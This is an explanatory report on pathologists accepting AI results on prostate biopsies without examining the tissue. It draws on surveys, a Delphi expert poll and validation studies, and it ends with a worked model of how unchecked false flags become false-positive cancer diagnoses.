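# Pathologists accepting AI diagnoses without checking the tissue: evidence, overdiagnosis and safeguards

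## How biopsies are read with AI, and what checking the tissue involves

Pathologists are doctors who diagnose disease by examining tissue, and their reports establish the diagnosis of cancer for most solid tumours. In the past few years, they have begun using machine-learning software that marks suspected cancer on scanned slides, proposes a grade, and measures features that pathologists otherwise estimate by eye. The pathologist still signs the report and should first confirm the software's result by looking at the tissue. Some experts doubt that this will always happen. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Evaluation of Prostate Pathology* (Egevad, Camilloni and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which specialists agreed that hurried colleagues may take "shortcuts", and the paper names overdiagnosis of cancer as one possible result.

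How much work pathologists save by accepting an AI result without checking the tissue depends on the result. A gland flagged as suspicious takes seconds to check, while checking a "no cancer" result can take as long as reading the slide without AI. Checking times for prostate biopsies span this whole range. AI tools for these biopsies are also the most mature in the pathology of the urinary and male genital organs, according to Patel, Parwani and Satturwar (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology*.

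### From needle to report

A urologist uses a hollow needle to take thin cylinders of tissue, called cores, from the prostate. Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, write that urologists usually take 12 to 18 cores per patient, because examining more tissue raises the chance of finding a cancer. Laboratory staff fix the cores in formalin, embed them in paraffin wax, cut sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and place them on glass slides. Unstained tissue is almost transparent, so they add haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. In a digital laboratory, a scanner then photographs the slide, often at 40× magnification. Tan‐Garcia, Chua and Leow (2025), in *Computational pathology in the age of artificial intelligence*, note that the image commonly measures 100,000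 by 100,000 pixels.

Any of these steps can leave marks unrelated to disease, such as a fold in the tissue, an air bubble or a patch of heavy stain. Pathologists mostly ignore these marks, but software does so less reliably, which matters for several of the errors below.

Pathologists alternate between magnifications when they read a biopsy. Zarella, McClintock and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and digital pathology*, describe this as a constant trade between detail and field of view. At low power, the pathologist looks at the architecture of the tissue. Benign prostate glands tend to be large with wavy outlines, while cancer tends to form small, crowded glands that push in between them. At high power, the pathologist can see the nuclei and the thin outer layer of basal cells that benign glands usually keep and cancerous ones lose. Several harmless conditions closely resemble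 cancer. Egevad and colleagues list adenosis (a benign crowding of small glands) and regrowth after atrophy among them, along with normal structures that the needle sometimes catches, such as the seminal vesicle.

When doubt remains, the pathologist can order immunohistochemistry (IHC), which uses antibodies to stain particular proteins, such as those in the basal cells. The pathologist can also ask a colleague for a second opinion. The pathologist then grades any cancer, measures its extent, notes features such as growth along nerves, and signs the report. According to Saraf and colleagues, reporting a case takes from 20 minutes to more than an hour.

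Morphological verification means that the pathologist personally examines the shape and arrangement of the cells and glands. A pathologist who reports the AI's result without doing this has accepted the result unverified.

### The grade

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how its glands are arranged. In Gleason pattern 3 the tumour still forms separate glands, in pattern 4 the glands are fused or poorly formed, and in pattern 5 hardly any glands remain. On a biopsy, the pathologist adds the number of the most common pattern to the number of the highest other pattern, or doubles the number if only one pattern is present. The resulting Gleason score places the tumour in one of five grade groups (GG).

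| Grade group | Gleason score | Typical make-up |
|---|---|---|
| GG1 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Pattern 3 only |
| GG2 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Mostly pattern 3, some pattern 4 |
| GG3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Mostly pattern 4, some pattern 3 |
| GG4 | 8 | Usually pattern 4 only |
| GG5 | 9 or 10 | Pattern 5, alone or with pattern 4 |

The grade strongly influences the choice of treatment, but pathologists do not agree on it very well. Egevad and colleagues cite studies in which specialists in prostate pathology reached a weighted kappa of 0.48 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When researchers say that software graded a tumour too high, they mean higher than a reference panel did, and another panel might have graded it differently.

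### Where the software comes in

Some AI programs run before a pathologist opens the case to check image quality, put urgent cases at the top of the list, or screen slides for suspicious areas. Leica Biosystems (2026) announced in August that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its AI-assisted quality control software, which the company calls an industry first. Other programs run while the pathologist reads the slide and overlay their results on the image.

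In a third arrangement, the pathologist uses the software only after finishing a first reading. Ibex Prostate Detect, formerly Galen Second Read, works this way and is meant to catch tumours that the first reading missed. It raises alerts for a case or a slide and adds a heatmap (CAP Today, *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect*, 2025). Clarke's *FDA grants 510(k) clearance to AI-powered prostate cancer diagnostic* (2025) reports that pathologists working without the software had missed 13% of the cancers it identified.

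One algorithm can serve in all these positions, but Zarella and colleagues argue that a laboratory must validate each use separately. They also argue that it must test the pathologist working with the tool instead of the tool alone, because the tool may change how the pathologist behaves. That seems right, since a pathologist who sees the algorithm's answer first is checking a proposal instead of comparing it with a diagnosis they have already made.

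### What each kind of output asks of the pathologist

The simplest output is a flag. Paige Prostate, the first AI tool the FDA authorised for detecting prostate cancer in biopsies, marks the area most likely to contain cancer for the pathologist to review, according to RAPS's *FDA OKs new pathology AI software, launches AI-enabled device database*. To verify a flag, the pathologist zooms in and judges the glands. This takes seconds if the glands are plainly malignant or the flagged area is plainly a fold in the tissue. Benign tissue that resembles cancer takes longer to judge and may need immunohistochemistry (IHC).

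A heatmap colours the slide by suspicion or by tissue type. The system that Saraf and colleagues tested shows benign tissue in green, pattern 3 in yellow, pattern 4 in light blue and pattern 5 in deep blue. Pathologists need to examine each coloured patch as they would a flagged area. They also need to examine the areas without a warning colour, since the map implies that nothing is wrong there. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) cautions that heatmaps can help in reviewing errors but do not faithfully explain the software's result or prove that it is valid.

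Checking a grade takes more than a quick look, because the pathologist has to name the pattern in each area of tumour and then judge the proportions. In a study by Saraf and colleagues, reference specialists placed 24 slides in GG2, but the software placed 16 of them in GG3. In seven of the 16, it had labelled small areas of pattern 3 as pattern 4, which was enough to change the grade because the slides held little tumour. A pathologist who glanced at such a slide would have seen cancer that did contain some pattern 4, and would have had little reason to question the grade.

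Measurements are even harder to check. Before laboratories run genetic tests on the tissue, they need to know what percentage of the cells in an area are tumour cells. In an area with 400 nuclei, the difference between 30% and 40% is 40 nuclei, which a pathologist can only confirm by counting. The length of a tumour in millimetres is easier to check because the viewing software has a ruler. Pathologists can spot some faults without looking at the tissue. Egevad and colleagues point out that separately trained models can contradict each other, as when one detects cancer and the other measures its length as 0 mm.

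A "no cancer" result has no particular spot to check, so verifying it means searching the slide. An image of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels would fill about 4,800 ordinary high-definition screens at full resolution, or about 300 at a quarter of the magnification. Much of a biopsy slide is empty glass, so there are far fewer screens of tissue to search, but checking them still takes as much work as an ordinary reading. Any time AI saves on negative slides must therefore come mostly from searching them less thoroughly.

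Software can also draft the report. Yousef and colleagues mention agentic systems, programs that carry out several steps in a row, which may route cases and write drafts. The pathologist has to check each statement in a draft in the way that suits its kind, and also notice what is missing. For example, the system of Saraf and colleagues has no separate output for intraductal carcinoma, a growth of tumour inside the ducts that can matter clinically, because the developers labelled this growth as pattern 4 in training. A report written only from the system's output would not mention it.

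Some AI tools estimate a patient's prognosis, which a pathologist cannot check by examining the tissue. ArteraAI Prostate, for example, combines the biopsy image with clinical data to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. The pathologist can still confirm that the slide is sound and the diagnosis is correct.

### Errors by the software and errors by the reader

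Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a detection tool works by itself. Sensitivity is the share of diseased samples that it flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free samples that it leaves unflagged. Saraf and colleagues tested software on 150 slides, of which two specialists judged 109 malignant and 41 benign. The software flagged all 109 malignant slides (a sensitivity of 100%) and left 38 of the 41 benign slides unflagged (a specificity of 93%).

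Developers choose the cutoff above which the software raises a flag. Lowering it increases sensitivity but reduces specificity, and most developers err towards flagging. Patel and colleagues report sensitivities of 97–98% and specificities of 75–84%. At the lowest specificity, the software flags one benign sample in four. Saraf and colleagues deliberately trained their system to treat two doubtful findings as pattern 3 cancer: a precancerous change called high-grade prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia, and small clusters of atypical glands that fall short of a diagnosis. The system's output was meant to prompt pathologists to look at the tissue, so a pathologist who copies it into the report is using a prompt as a diagnosis.

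Accepting an AI diagnosis without checking the tissue would be a case of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) distinguish two errors that result from this bias. In a commission error, the reader acts on a wrong alert, for instance by reporting cancer where the software has flagged a fold in the tissue. In an omission error, the reader misses something because the software did not flag it. Only commission errors can produce a diagnosis of cancer that is not there.

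The bias is hard to measure because a pathologist who agrees with wrong software might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers therefore look for negative consultations, cases in which wrong advice turns a reader's correct judgment into a wrong one. This requires a record of the reader's judgment without the advice. Estimates of a continuous quantity, such as a cell percentage, can also show a subtler effect called anchoring, in which the reader's estimate moves towards the software's number without matching it.

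### Three outcomes that share a name

A false-positive diagnosis is a report of cancer or a precancerous lesion in tissue that has neither. In the study by Saraf and colleagues, the software classified a tissue fold on one benign slide as high-grade tumour and assigned it Grade Group 5 (GG5), the most aggressive grade. If a pathologist had signed that result, a man without cancer would have been diagnosed with an aggressive one.

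Overgrading is giving a real cancer a higher grade than its tissue pattern warrants. The same software found all 109 cancers, but it placed 47 in a higher grade group (GG) than the specialists did and only five in a lower one. Two of the 47 were GG2 tumours that it called GG5 because of artefacts. The slides were hand-stained and scanned on a single machine, and 38 of the cancers were GG5 while only four were GG1, so the figures are weak evidence of how often overgrading would occur elsewhere.

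Overdiagnosis in the strict sense is the correct diagnosis of a cancer that would never have harmed the patient. Suppose a pathologist correctly reports a tiny GG1 tumour in a man of 78, and he dies of heart disease nine years later without the tumour ever having troubled him. He lived as a cancer patient, and perhaps had treatment, without benefit. Checking the tissue cannot prevent this, since a careful look at the slide would only confirm the tumour.

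Writers on pathology AI often call any of these "overdiagnosis". Egevad and colleagues use the word for false-positive cancer. Yousef and colleagues use "over-diagnosis" in a way that is closer to the strict sense, warning that better performance figures might lead to it and to over-testing without any benefit to patients. These outcomes have different remedies, so a warning about overdiagnosis is of little use unless readers know which one the writer means.

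### Approved tools, actual use and workload

US regulators have authorised few AI tools for reading tissue slides. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts ten devices under the pathology panel and 1,230 under radiology among the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices up to June 2026. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* (Matzko, Kucukgoz and colleagues, 2026), whose search ended in February 2026, identifies four FDA-authorised tools that analyse whole-slide images for cancer, one of which reads loose cells instead of tissue. It discusses at least nine tools with the European CE mark.

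*AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026), a survey by the consultancy Innolitics, counts seven whole-slide tools, but four are stain-scoring systems from 2004 to 2009. The other three are Paige Prostate (authorised in 2021), Ibex's second reader (January 2025) and ArteraAI Prostate (July 2025). All three are for the prostate, and none assigns a Gleason grade. Grading tools are sold in Europe, where Egevad and colleagues list five with a CE mark.

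Announcements can make the field look further along than it is. Tan‐Garcia and colleagues describe Paige PanCancer Detect, which looks for suspicious areas in many organs, as approved in April 2025. But the press release they cite reports only a breakthrough designation, which the FDA gives to products still awaiting authorisation. In 2026 Leica added that product and the Paige prostate suite to its online AI store for research use only, according to Pharmaceutical Manufacturer's *Leica Biosystems brings Tempus pathology products to Aperio AI Store*.

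Nobody seems to have counted how many pathologists use AI for routine diagnosis. Patel and colleagues name some adopters, including Fimlab Laboratories in Finland and the Medipath network in France. *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory*, a June 2025 account from one laboratory, states that its authors knew of no earlier report on AI in pathologists' everyday workflow.

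This software can read only scanned slides, which limits how widely it can be used. Most US laboratories still make their primary diagnoses from glass slides under a microscope, according to Innolitics. *Digital Pathology in South Africa*, a survey of histopathologists, found that 22% used digital pathology in routine diagnostic work and 3% did so daily. *Pathologists' user experience in the era of digital pathology*, a Jordanian survey, found that about 70% of respondents reported having a scanner, but only 10% used digital slides in routine diagnosis.

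The shortage of pathologists is often mentioned, but there are few figures on it. Patel and colleagues forecast a workforce shortfall of about 40% in 2030. Workload is easier to estimate. The South African respondents' laboratories each reported about 26,000 cases a year, with about seven histopathologists. That is about 3,700 cases per pathologist, or 17 per working day in a 220-day year, which leaves 28 minutes per case in an eight-hour day with no teaching, meetings or breaks. Many specimens need only a few minutes, but a prostate biopsy takes from 20 minutes to more than an hour and can use up the time of two or three average cases.

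## What experts and surveys say about skipped checks

Egevad and colleagues took their warning about shortcuts from *Computational pathology in 2030* (Berbís, McClintock and colleagues, 2023), a poll of 24 experts on how AI would change pathology by the end of the decade. Other researchers have since asked pathologists, doctors in other fields and patients about related matters. Nearly all of this evidence is either predictions about other people or people's accounts of their own habits.

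### The Delphi poll

Berbís and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. They invited 39 people with a medical degree or doctorate who had published on AI in pathology between 2016 and 2020. Twenty-four accepted, most of them from North America and Europe, and all completed the three rounds.

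In December 2020 the experts answered 12 open questions. Two of the researchers condensed the answers into 180 statements, and in January 2021 the experts rated each statement from 1 to 7. In February and March they saw the group's median next to their own earlier rating and could change their ratings of any statement that had not reached consensus.

Consensus required an interquartile range of 1 or less, meaning that the middle half of the ratings lay within one point of each other. The number of statements that met this standard rose from 48 after the second round to 141 after the third. Some experts may have changed their minds for good reasons, but people who see the group's median tend to move towards it, so part of the agreement probably comes from the procedure.

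The 24 experts reached consensus on the statement "Hurried pathologists will often take 'shortcuts' by accepting AI interpretations without verification". Their mean rating was 5.08 (standard deviation 1.02) and the median was 5 (interquartile range 5 to 6), where 5 means "agree" and 6 means "strongly agree". Eleven experts chose 5, and about three-quarters or more chose 5 or higher. A few must have been neutral or disagreed, since the mean would otherwise be higher.

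The agreement was broad but mild. Berbís and colleagues highlight 100 statements on which the experts also leaned clearly one way. To count as clear agreement, a statement needed a mean and a median rating of at least 5. The shortcuts statement had the lowest mean of the 16 regulatory and ethical statements among the 100, and that mean would have fallen below 5 if three experts had each rated the statement one point lower.

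The same experts were more confident in several other predictions, some of which would make shortcuts harder. In the table, 5 means "agree" or "likely", depending on the question, and 6 means "strongly agree" or "very likely".

| Prediction for 2030, shortened | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried pathologists will often accept AI results without verification | 5.08 | 5 |
| AI will process most clearly negative samples automatically | 5.13 | 5 |
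| Software will ensure that pathologists view all relevant areas before finalising a report | 5.42 | 6 |
| Diagnostic accuracy will increase | 5.67 | 6 |
| A second reading will be mandatory if the pathologist and the AI disagree | 5.79 | 6 |
| Pathologists will still be legally responsible for diagnoses made with AI | 6.25 | 7 |

Under the second prediction in the table, laboratories would accept AI diagnoses without checking the tissue as a matter of policy, at least for negative samples. The experts therefore did not regard every skipped check as a lapse.

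The experts reached no consensus on whether pathologists would make diagnoses against their own judgment because the software recommended it, or on whether anyone could ensure that pathologists took full responsibility for double-checking the AI's diagnoses. They did agree that a pathologist short of time might not look at the tissue. The difference between not looking and looking but deferring to the software matters for prevention, because a pathologist who has not looked has no opinion of their own to defend.

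### From shortcuts to overdiagnosis

Egevad and colleagues changed the statement slightly when they cited it. They wrote that hurried pathologists "may often" take shortcuts, which is weaker than the original "will often". They also narrowed the statement by writing that these pathologists would not verify the diagnosis "morphologically". The experts had rated a statement about verification in general, which could include ordering an extra stain or asking a colleague.

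Linking shortcuts to overdiagnosis requires a larger inference. Egevad and colleagues reason that pathologists may automatically accept whatever diagnosis the AI suggests, and that this could cause errors "such as overdiagnosis of cancer". The statement that the experts rated does not mention errors, and an unverified "no cancer" result could just as well lead to a missed tumour. The experts also expected accuracy to improve overall, which is compatible with the warning because a tool can prevent more errors than it causes.

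Egevad and colleagues argue separately that the errors would lean towards diagnosing too much cancer, because the software tended to flag too readily in many of the studies they reviewed. They see an "obvious risk" of overdiagnosis if an inexperienced pathologist uses such a tool, and they compare it with the effect of overusing immunohistochemistry. They also suspect that the pathologists in one study largely accepted the AI's results, because their reading times were very short.

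This argument is stronger than the poll because it rests on measured properties of the software, but it concerns inexperience, whereas the poll was about hurry. An inexperienced pathologist may examine a flagged gland carefully and still mistake a benign imitation for cancer, so they need training or a second opinion. More time would help a hurried specialist, who would recognise the imitation but may never look at it.

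Lars Egevad and Brett Delahunt co-wrote both papers, so the review also doesn't independently confirm the poll and partly repeats a view they had already helped to publish. Egevad and two of the review's other authors, Martin Eklund and Kimmo Kartasalo, hold shares in Clinsight AB, which develops AI algorithms. The shares are not an obvious reason to doubt the warning that doctors will trust AI too much, because that warning does little to help such a company. They are more relevant to the review's position that pathologists, not software developers, should bear legal responsibility for the final diagnosis.

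### What the experts could know in 2021

In early 2021, the experts were predicting behaviour that very few of them could have observed for long. Berbís and colleagues wrote that typical laboratories had not yet adopted any AI algorithm for routine use, and that few studies had examined how AI tools affect pathologists' behaviour. The experts could still know from experience how software performed on test slides and how colleagues behaved under pressure.

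The choice of experts also limits what the poll can show. Berbís and colleagues call them "early adopters", and most had developed or evaluated AI tools. The panel included no pathologists without AI experience, no trainees and no technicians. These groups would have to use software they had not helped to build or test, and they may be more suspicious of it or more willing to defer to it.

On the other hand, the experts seem more likely to have played down the danger of overreliance on AI than to have exaggerated it. Several of the paper's authors declared shares, fees or advisory posts with companies in the field, and the panel was optimistic about most uses of AI.

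The word "often" is also vague. One expert may have pictured a shortcut in one case out of 50 and another in one out of three, and both could have chosen 5. The poll is good evidence that informed people thought the problem plausible, but it provides hardly any evidence of how large the problem is, and no rate for estimating how many patients would receive a wrong diagnosis.

### What pathologists say they do

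Most pathologists who use AI say they check its results. *A quantitative study of pathologists’ perceptions towards artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 224 pathologists from more than 120 Chinese hospitals in August 2024. Of the 85 who had used AI for diagnosis, 79 (93%) said they verified its results. Of all 224, 84% said they would re-examine a case if the AI disagreed with them, and 82% worried that AI could lead to diagnostic errors.

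The users had reason to be careful, as 49 of the 85 had encountered inaccurate results. But the 93% is a share of pathologists, and the share of cases they verified could be much lower. A pathologist who examines every flagged gland at high power and one who glances at the heatmap before signing could both truthfully say they verify. The sample was also not random. Ye and colleagues recruited through a network of hospitals studying cervical cancer and asked participants to pass the survey on. About a quarter of the respondents specialised in reading loose cells instead of tissue.

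Another answer in the same survey fits the Delphi warning better. Of the 122 pathologists who said they trusted AI results, 113 gave faster diagnosis as a reason and 113 gave a lighter workload. Neither is a reason to think a result is correct. If pathologists value the software mainly because it saves time, careful checking takes away some of that benefit.

In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) surveyed eight pathologists at three English hospitals who had each reported at least 50 prostate biopsies with the help of Paige's software. Three were concerned that the AI might influence their own opinion on the Gleason grade, three were not, and two were neutral. These answers are more candid than most surveys get, perhaps because a question about being influenced does not suggest carelessness.

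The eight were much more confident about negative results. They ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the software's most useful function, and all felt confident that tissue without a flag would prove benign on review in most cases. Results from the same project suggest some caution. In one phase, at two of the hospitals, the software found nothing suspicious in 54 cases, but the final reports recorded cancer in two of these and suspicious glands short of a cancer diagnosis in nine. In a later phase, six of 120 such cases had suspicious glands and none had cancer. Browning and colleagues recommend that pathologists continue to examine all the tissue on the slide. If pathologists did stop checking because they trusted the software, they would probably start with negative results, and the resulting errors would be missed cancers.

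### Judging others and judging oneself

Health professionals are much more likely to predict uncritical use of AI in general than to report it in themselves. In *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals*, a 2026 international survey, 81% of respondents feared that staff might accept AI recommendations without reflection. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 81% of 524 members of the public were very or extremely concerned that future doctors would rely on AI without questioning its results.

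In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read brain scans remotely with software that flags bleeding. Only four (6%) agreed that they tended to examine a scan less thoroughly after the software had flagged no bleeding. Del Gaizo and colleagues caution that the survey did not measure behaviour, because respondents may give the answer that makes them look professional.

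The gap between 81% and 6% shows how much the answer depends on whether people are asked about themselves or others, but it is not a precise measure because the surveys covered different professions and asked different questions. People tend to underreport their own lapses, and they may overestimate those of others, especially when a survey describes a danger and asks how much it worries them.

The wording of a survey question can also lead respondents to express concern. In *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a 2026 survey of specialists who perform procedures on the lungs and airways, only 38% already knew the term "automation bias". After reading a definition, 81% judged it clinically relevant. They may have recognised something they had seen at work or just agreed that the definition sounded serious.

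Reports about particular colleagues are somewhat better evidence because they at least claim to describe real events. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, a 2026 interview study in cancer care, a small number of participants said they had already noticed automation bias around them. One said some reviewers tended to "just buy the AI's decision" when the software had pointed to something. Others said it was easy to click and move on without verifying the result. These accounts are close to what the Delphi experts predicted, but a few anecdotes cannot show how common the behavior is or whether any patient received a wrong diagnosis.

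### Reasons to doubt the warning

Some researchers who have put AI into clinical use think the danger is small. Van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024) describe CONFIDENT-B, a Dutch trial of software for detecting breast cancer cells in lymph nodes, in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*. They "firmly believe" that no pathologist is biased towards making more cancer diagnoses, with or without AI, because pathologists know the diagnostic pitfalls and what a cancer diagnosis means for the patient.

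They also cite an earlier study of the same software, in which three breast specialists read 102 cases. With AI, one of the three made a single false-positive diagnosis. With immunohistochemistry instead, two of them made one or two each. This is reassuring about specialists who know that researchers will check their answers against a reference. The CONFIDENT-B trial could not test the belief, because its pathologists ordered no confirming stain once they had reported cancer. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure false-positive readings.

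The belief is also about a slightly different claim. If the software flags too much tissue as cancer, pathologists who accept its results unchecked will overdiagnose even if they have no leaning towards cancer themselves, because its errors would pass straight into their reports. Routinely checking the tissue would protect patients, and the trial includes one instructive case on this point.

The pathologists in the trial said they checked every mark the software made unless they had already found an obvious metastasis. On one slide, the software outlined part of a small metastasis in the colours for low and medium suspicion, but the pathologist missed it and a later stain revealed it. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues assume the pathologist had not reviewed the mark, since marks of low suspicion very rarely turn out to be cancer. If they are right, an expert in a closely observed trial skipped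 a check that the group believed it always made. The error did not give anyone a false diagnosis of cancer.

A survey of 65 radiologists by Del Gaizo and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. About half (50.8%) trusted the software when it agreed with their own interpretation, but only two (3.1%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. If pathologists were this sceptical, false alerts would seldom lead to wrong diagnoses, because pathologists would not let the software overrule them.

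This finding may not carry over to pathology, for two reasons. These radiologists had a low opinion of their tool. Only 32% agreed it correctly identified most bleeds, and only 18% thought its false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable. A tool that is usually right might earn more trust, which would make its occasional errors harder to catch. The question also covered only cases where the AI contradicts an interpretation the doctor has already formed. The Delphi experts were worried about pathologists who accept the AI's answer before forming their own, and who would therefore never notice a conflict.

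Even doctors who distrust the software may not overrule it. Among the radiologists, 32% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode an AI recommendation, and 31% said that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their decisions. A pathologist with similar fears might check a doubtful focus and still report it as suspicious, in which case checking the tissue would not have prevented the error.

### What patients and their doctors expect

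Browning, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, surveyed 130 members of British prostate cancer support groups. They found that 94% were comfortable with AI assistance as long as a pathologist was responsible for interpreting the output and for the final report. Only 23% would accept an unchecked AI result of "no cancer", even if the pathologist had confidence in the software. One respondent described the danger as a gradual shift towards believing that whatever AI says must be right.

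An older and larger survey had similar results. In *The Use of Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence in Histopathological Diagnostic Assessment*, Rakovic, Colling and colleagues (2022) reported answers from 1,276 men who had had a prostate biopsy. Of these, 83% supported testing AI as an aid to pathologists. A common request among those who were unsure was for a person to be involved or to double-check the result.

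The doctors and nurses who treat these patients may be more willing than the patients to accept unchecked results. Browning and colleagues also asked clinicians who manage prostate cancer at one hospital, and five of the nine who replied would accept an unchecked benign result. Nine people are too few for a reliable comparison with the patients, but clinicians' attitudes matter because they act on the pathologist's report. A urologist who assumes that a pathologist has examined the tissue has little reason to question a diagnosis made by the software alone.

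All the patients wanted the laboratory to keep a record of the AI's output, and 85% wanted that record to include every detail. An investigator could later use the record to see what diagnosis the AI had given and whether the pathologist had changed it. If the diagnosis was unchanged, the investigator would still not know whether the pathologist had examined the tissue or signed without looking.

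## How accepting AI output unchecked could lead to overdiagnosis

A false flag harms a patient only if a pathologist reports it as cancer. The number of false-positive diagnoses depends on how often the software flags benign tissue, how often pathologists accept a flag without looking, and how often they recognise a false one when they do look. Researchers have measured the software's error rate many times, so it is possible to estimate how many false-positive diagnoses skipped checks could add. Checking the tissue can't prevent all overdiagnosis, because some of the cancers that the software finds are real but harmless.

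### Why the software flags benign tissue

When developers set their software to flag readily, they expect pathologists to discard the resulting false positives. Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2026) describe this expectation in *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*. The developers of GleasonAI, a grading model from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, meant it as a safety net and reasoned that the reporting pathologist would downgrade its false positives. Saraf and colleagues accepted 7.3% false positives, above the 5% limit they had set, also on the condition that pathologists would correct them.

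This is a sensible trade-off as long as somebody reviews the flags. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* (Evans and Snead, 2024) explains that a false flag mainly takes up the pathologist's time, whereas a missed tumour can leave the patient untreated. If the pathologist skips the review, the false flag harms the patient as well.

Setting an AI model to catch the last few cancers can make it flag many more benign slides. Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry*, tested a model on difficult slides, for which pathologists had needed extra stains. On slides from a Norwegian hospital, the model missed 9 of 105 cancers and flagged 9 of 129 benign slides when the cutoff was a cancer probability of 0.50. With the cutoff at 0.01, it missed none but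 flagged 25 benign slides. On slides from a Swiss laboratory, the same change raised the number of benign slides flagged from 11 to 31 out of 65. A flag in this study meant that a stain should be ordered, so a false flag would have led to an unnecessary stain. A pathologist who accepted the flags as diagnoses at the lower cutoff would have reported cancer on almost half of the benign Swiss slides.

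The software is also poor at recognising benign tissue that resembles cancer. Besides adenosis and regrowth after atrophy, Egevad and colleagues list Cowper's glands, the ejaculatory duct and clear cell cribriform hyperplasia, a harmless growth of large, sieve-like glands. The seminal vesicle is especially easy to mistake for cancer because its nuclei can look very abnormal. A pathologist can learn to recognise such tissue from a few examples, but developers struggle to collect the large number that a model needs.

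Saraf and colleagues' training data were similarly uneven, with about 263,000 annotated regions of tumour and 141,000 of benign tissue, but fewer than 7,000 each of inflammation and damaged tissue. All three of the software's false positives came from tissue folds or a staining artefact. Egevad and colleagues review another study in which the false positives included granulomatous prostatitis, an inflammation that can look like cancer.

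Pathologists who check the tissue can easily recognize a fold, but even careful ones can mistake benign adenosis for cancer, especially if they have already seen the software's cancer diagnosis.

### How often it happens

Egevad and colleagues report specificities of 87% to 98% for one algorithm, which its developers tested on biopsies from 423 men. Other tests give a wider range. The table below includes earlier results collected in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) and newer ones from Ji and colleagues (Swedish biopsies) and Saraf and colleagues (Indian biopsies). The Iraqi results come from *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025). All the figures are for software working alone, and pathologists who use it may do better or worse.

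| Test | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Paige algorithm, 1,876 cores (2021) | 99.3% | 97.7% |
| Paige algorithm, 600 cores (2021) | 93% | 99% |
| PANDA contest, two external sets (2022) | 75.2% and 84.3% | 98.6% and 97.7% |
| Biopsies from 423 men (2023) | 87–98% | 97–100% |
| Iraqi slides, three models (2025) | 94.5%, 88.4% and 85.4% | 97.1–98.9% |
| Swedish cores, two sets (2026) | 93.2% and 92.1% | 96.9% and 96.2% |
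| Indian slides (2026) | 92.7% | 100% |

The two lowest figures come from PANDA, a public contest in grading prostate biopsies that attracted about a thousand teams. They match the range Patel and colleagues give for prostate AI in general. That range is probably too pessimistic for products on sale.

The results from 2025 and 2026 are no better than the older ones. The purpose-built model from Karolinska had 94.5% specificity on the Iraqi slides. The other two were foundation models, general-purpose systems trained on huge collections of tissue images and then adapted to a task. They detected slightly more cancers but flagged two to three times as many benign slides. Ji and colleagues saw the same trade-off in most of the Swedish regions they studied.

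The figures are less precise than they look. Saraf and colleagues had only 41 benign slides, so the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 100%. Ji and colleagues had more than 6,000 benign cores, but they compared the software with a single pathologist. All the men in their study also had prostate cancer, so a false flag would have exaggerated a real cancer in most cases. Some apparent errors are disagreements between pathologists. In the Iraqi study, a third pathologist reread nine slides on which the diagnoses from at least two models differed seriously from those of both local pathologists. This resolved most of the discrepancies.

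GleasonAI also overestimated the probability of cancer, particularly when its estimate was high. This did not affect the grades it assigned, but a pathologist who saw the probability might trust a flag too much.

### A worked example

As an illustration with figures close to those above, suppose software with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 95% analyzes 1,000 slides, 300 of which contain cancer. It flags 294 of the slides with cancer and 35 of the 700 benign slides, so about one flag in nine is false.

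Let *s* be the share of flags that pathologists accept without checking, and *c* the share of false flags that they recognise when they do check. Every unchecked false flag ends up in a report. So does every false flag that a pathologist checks but fails to recognise, which is a share of (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*). The expected number of false-positive diagnoses is therefore:

35 × (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*))

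| Share of flags accepted unchecked (*s*) | Checking catches 90% (*c* = 0.9) | Checking catches 50% (*c* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| 0.2 | 9.8 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 19.3 | 26.3 |
| 1 | 35 | 35 |

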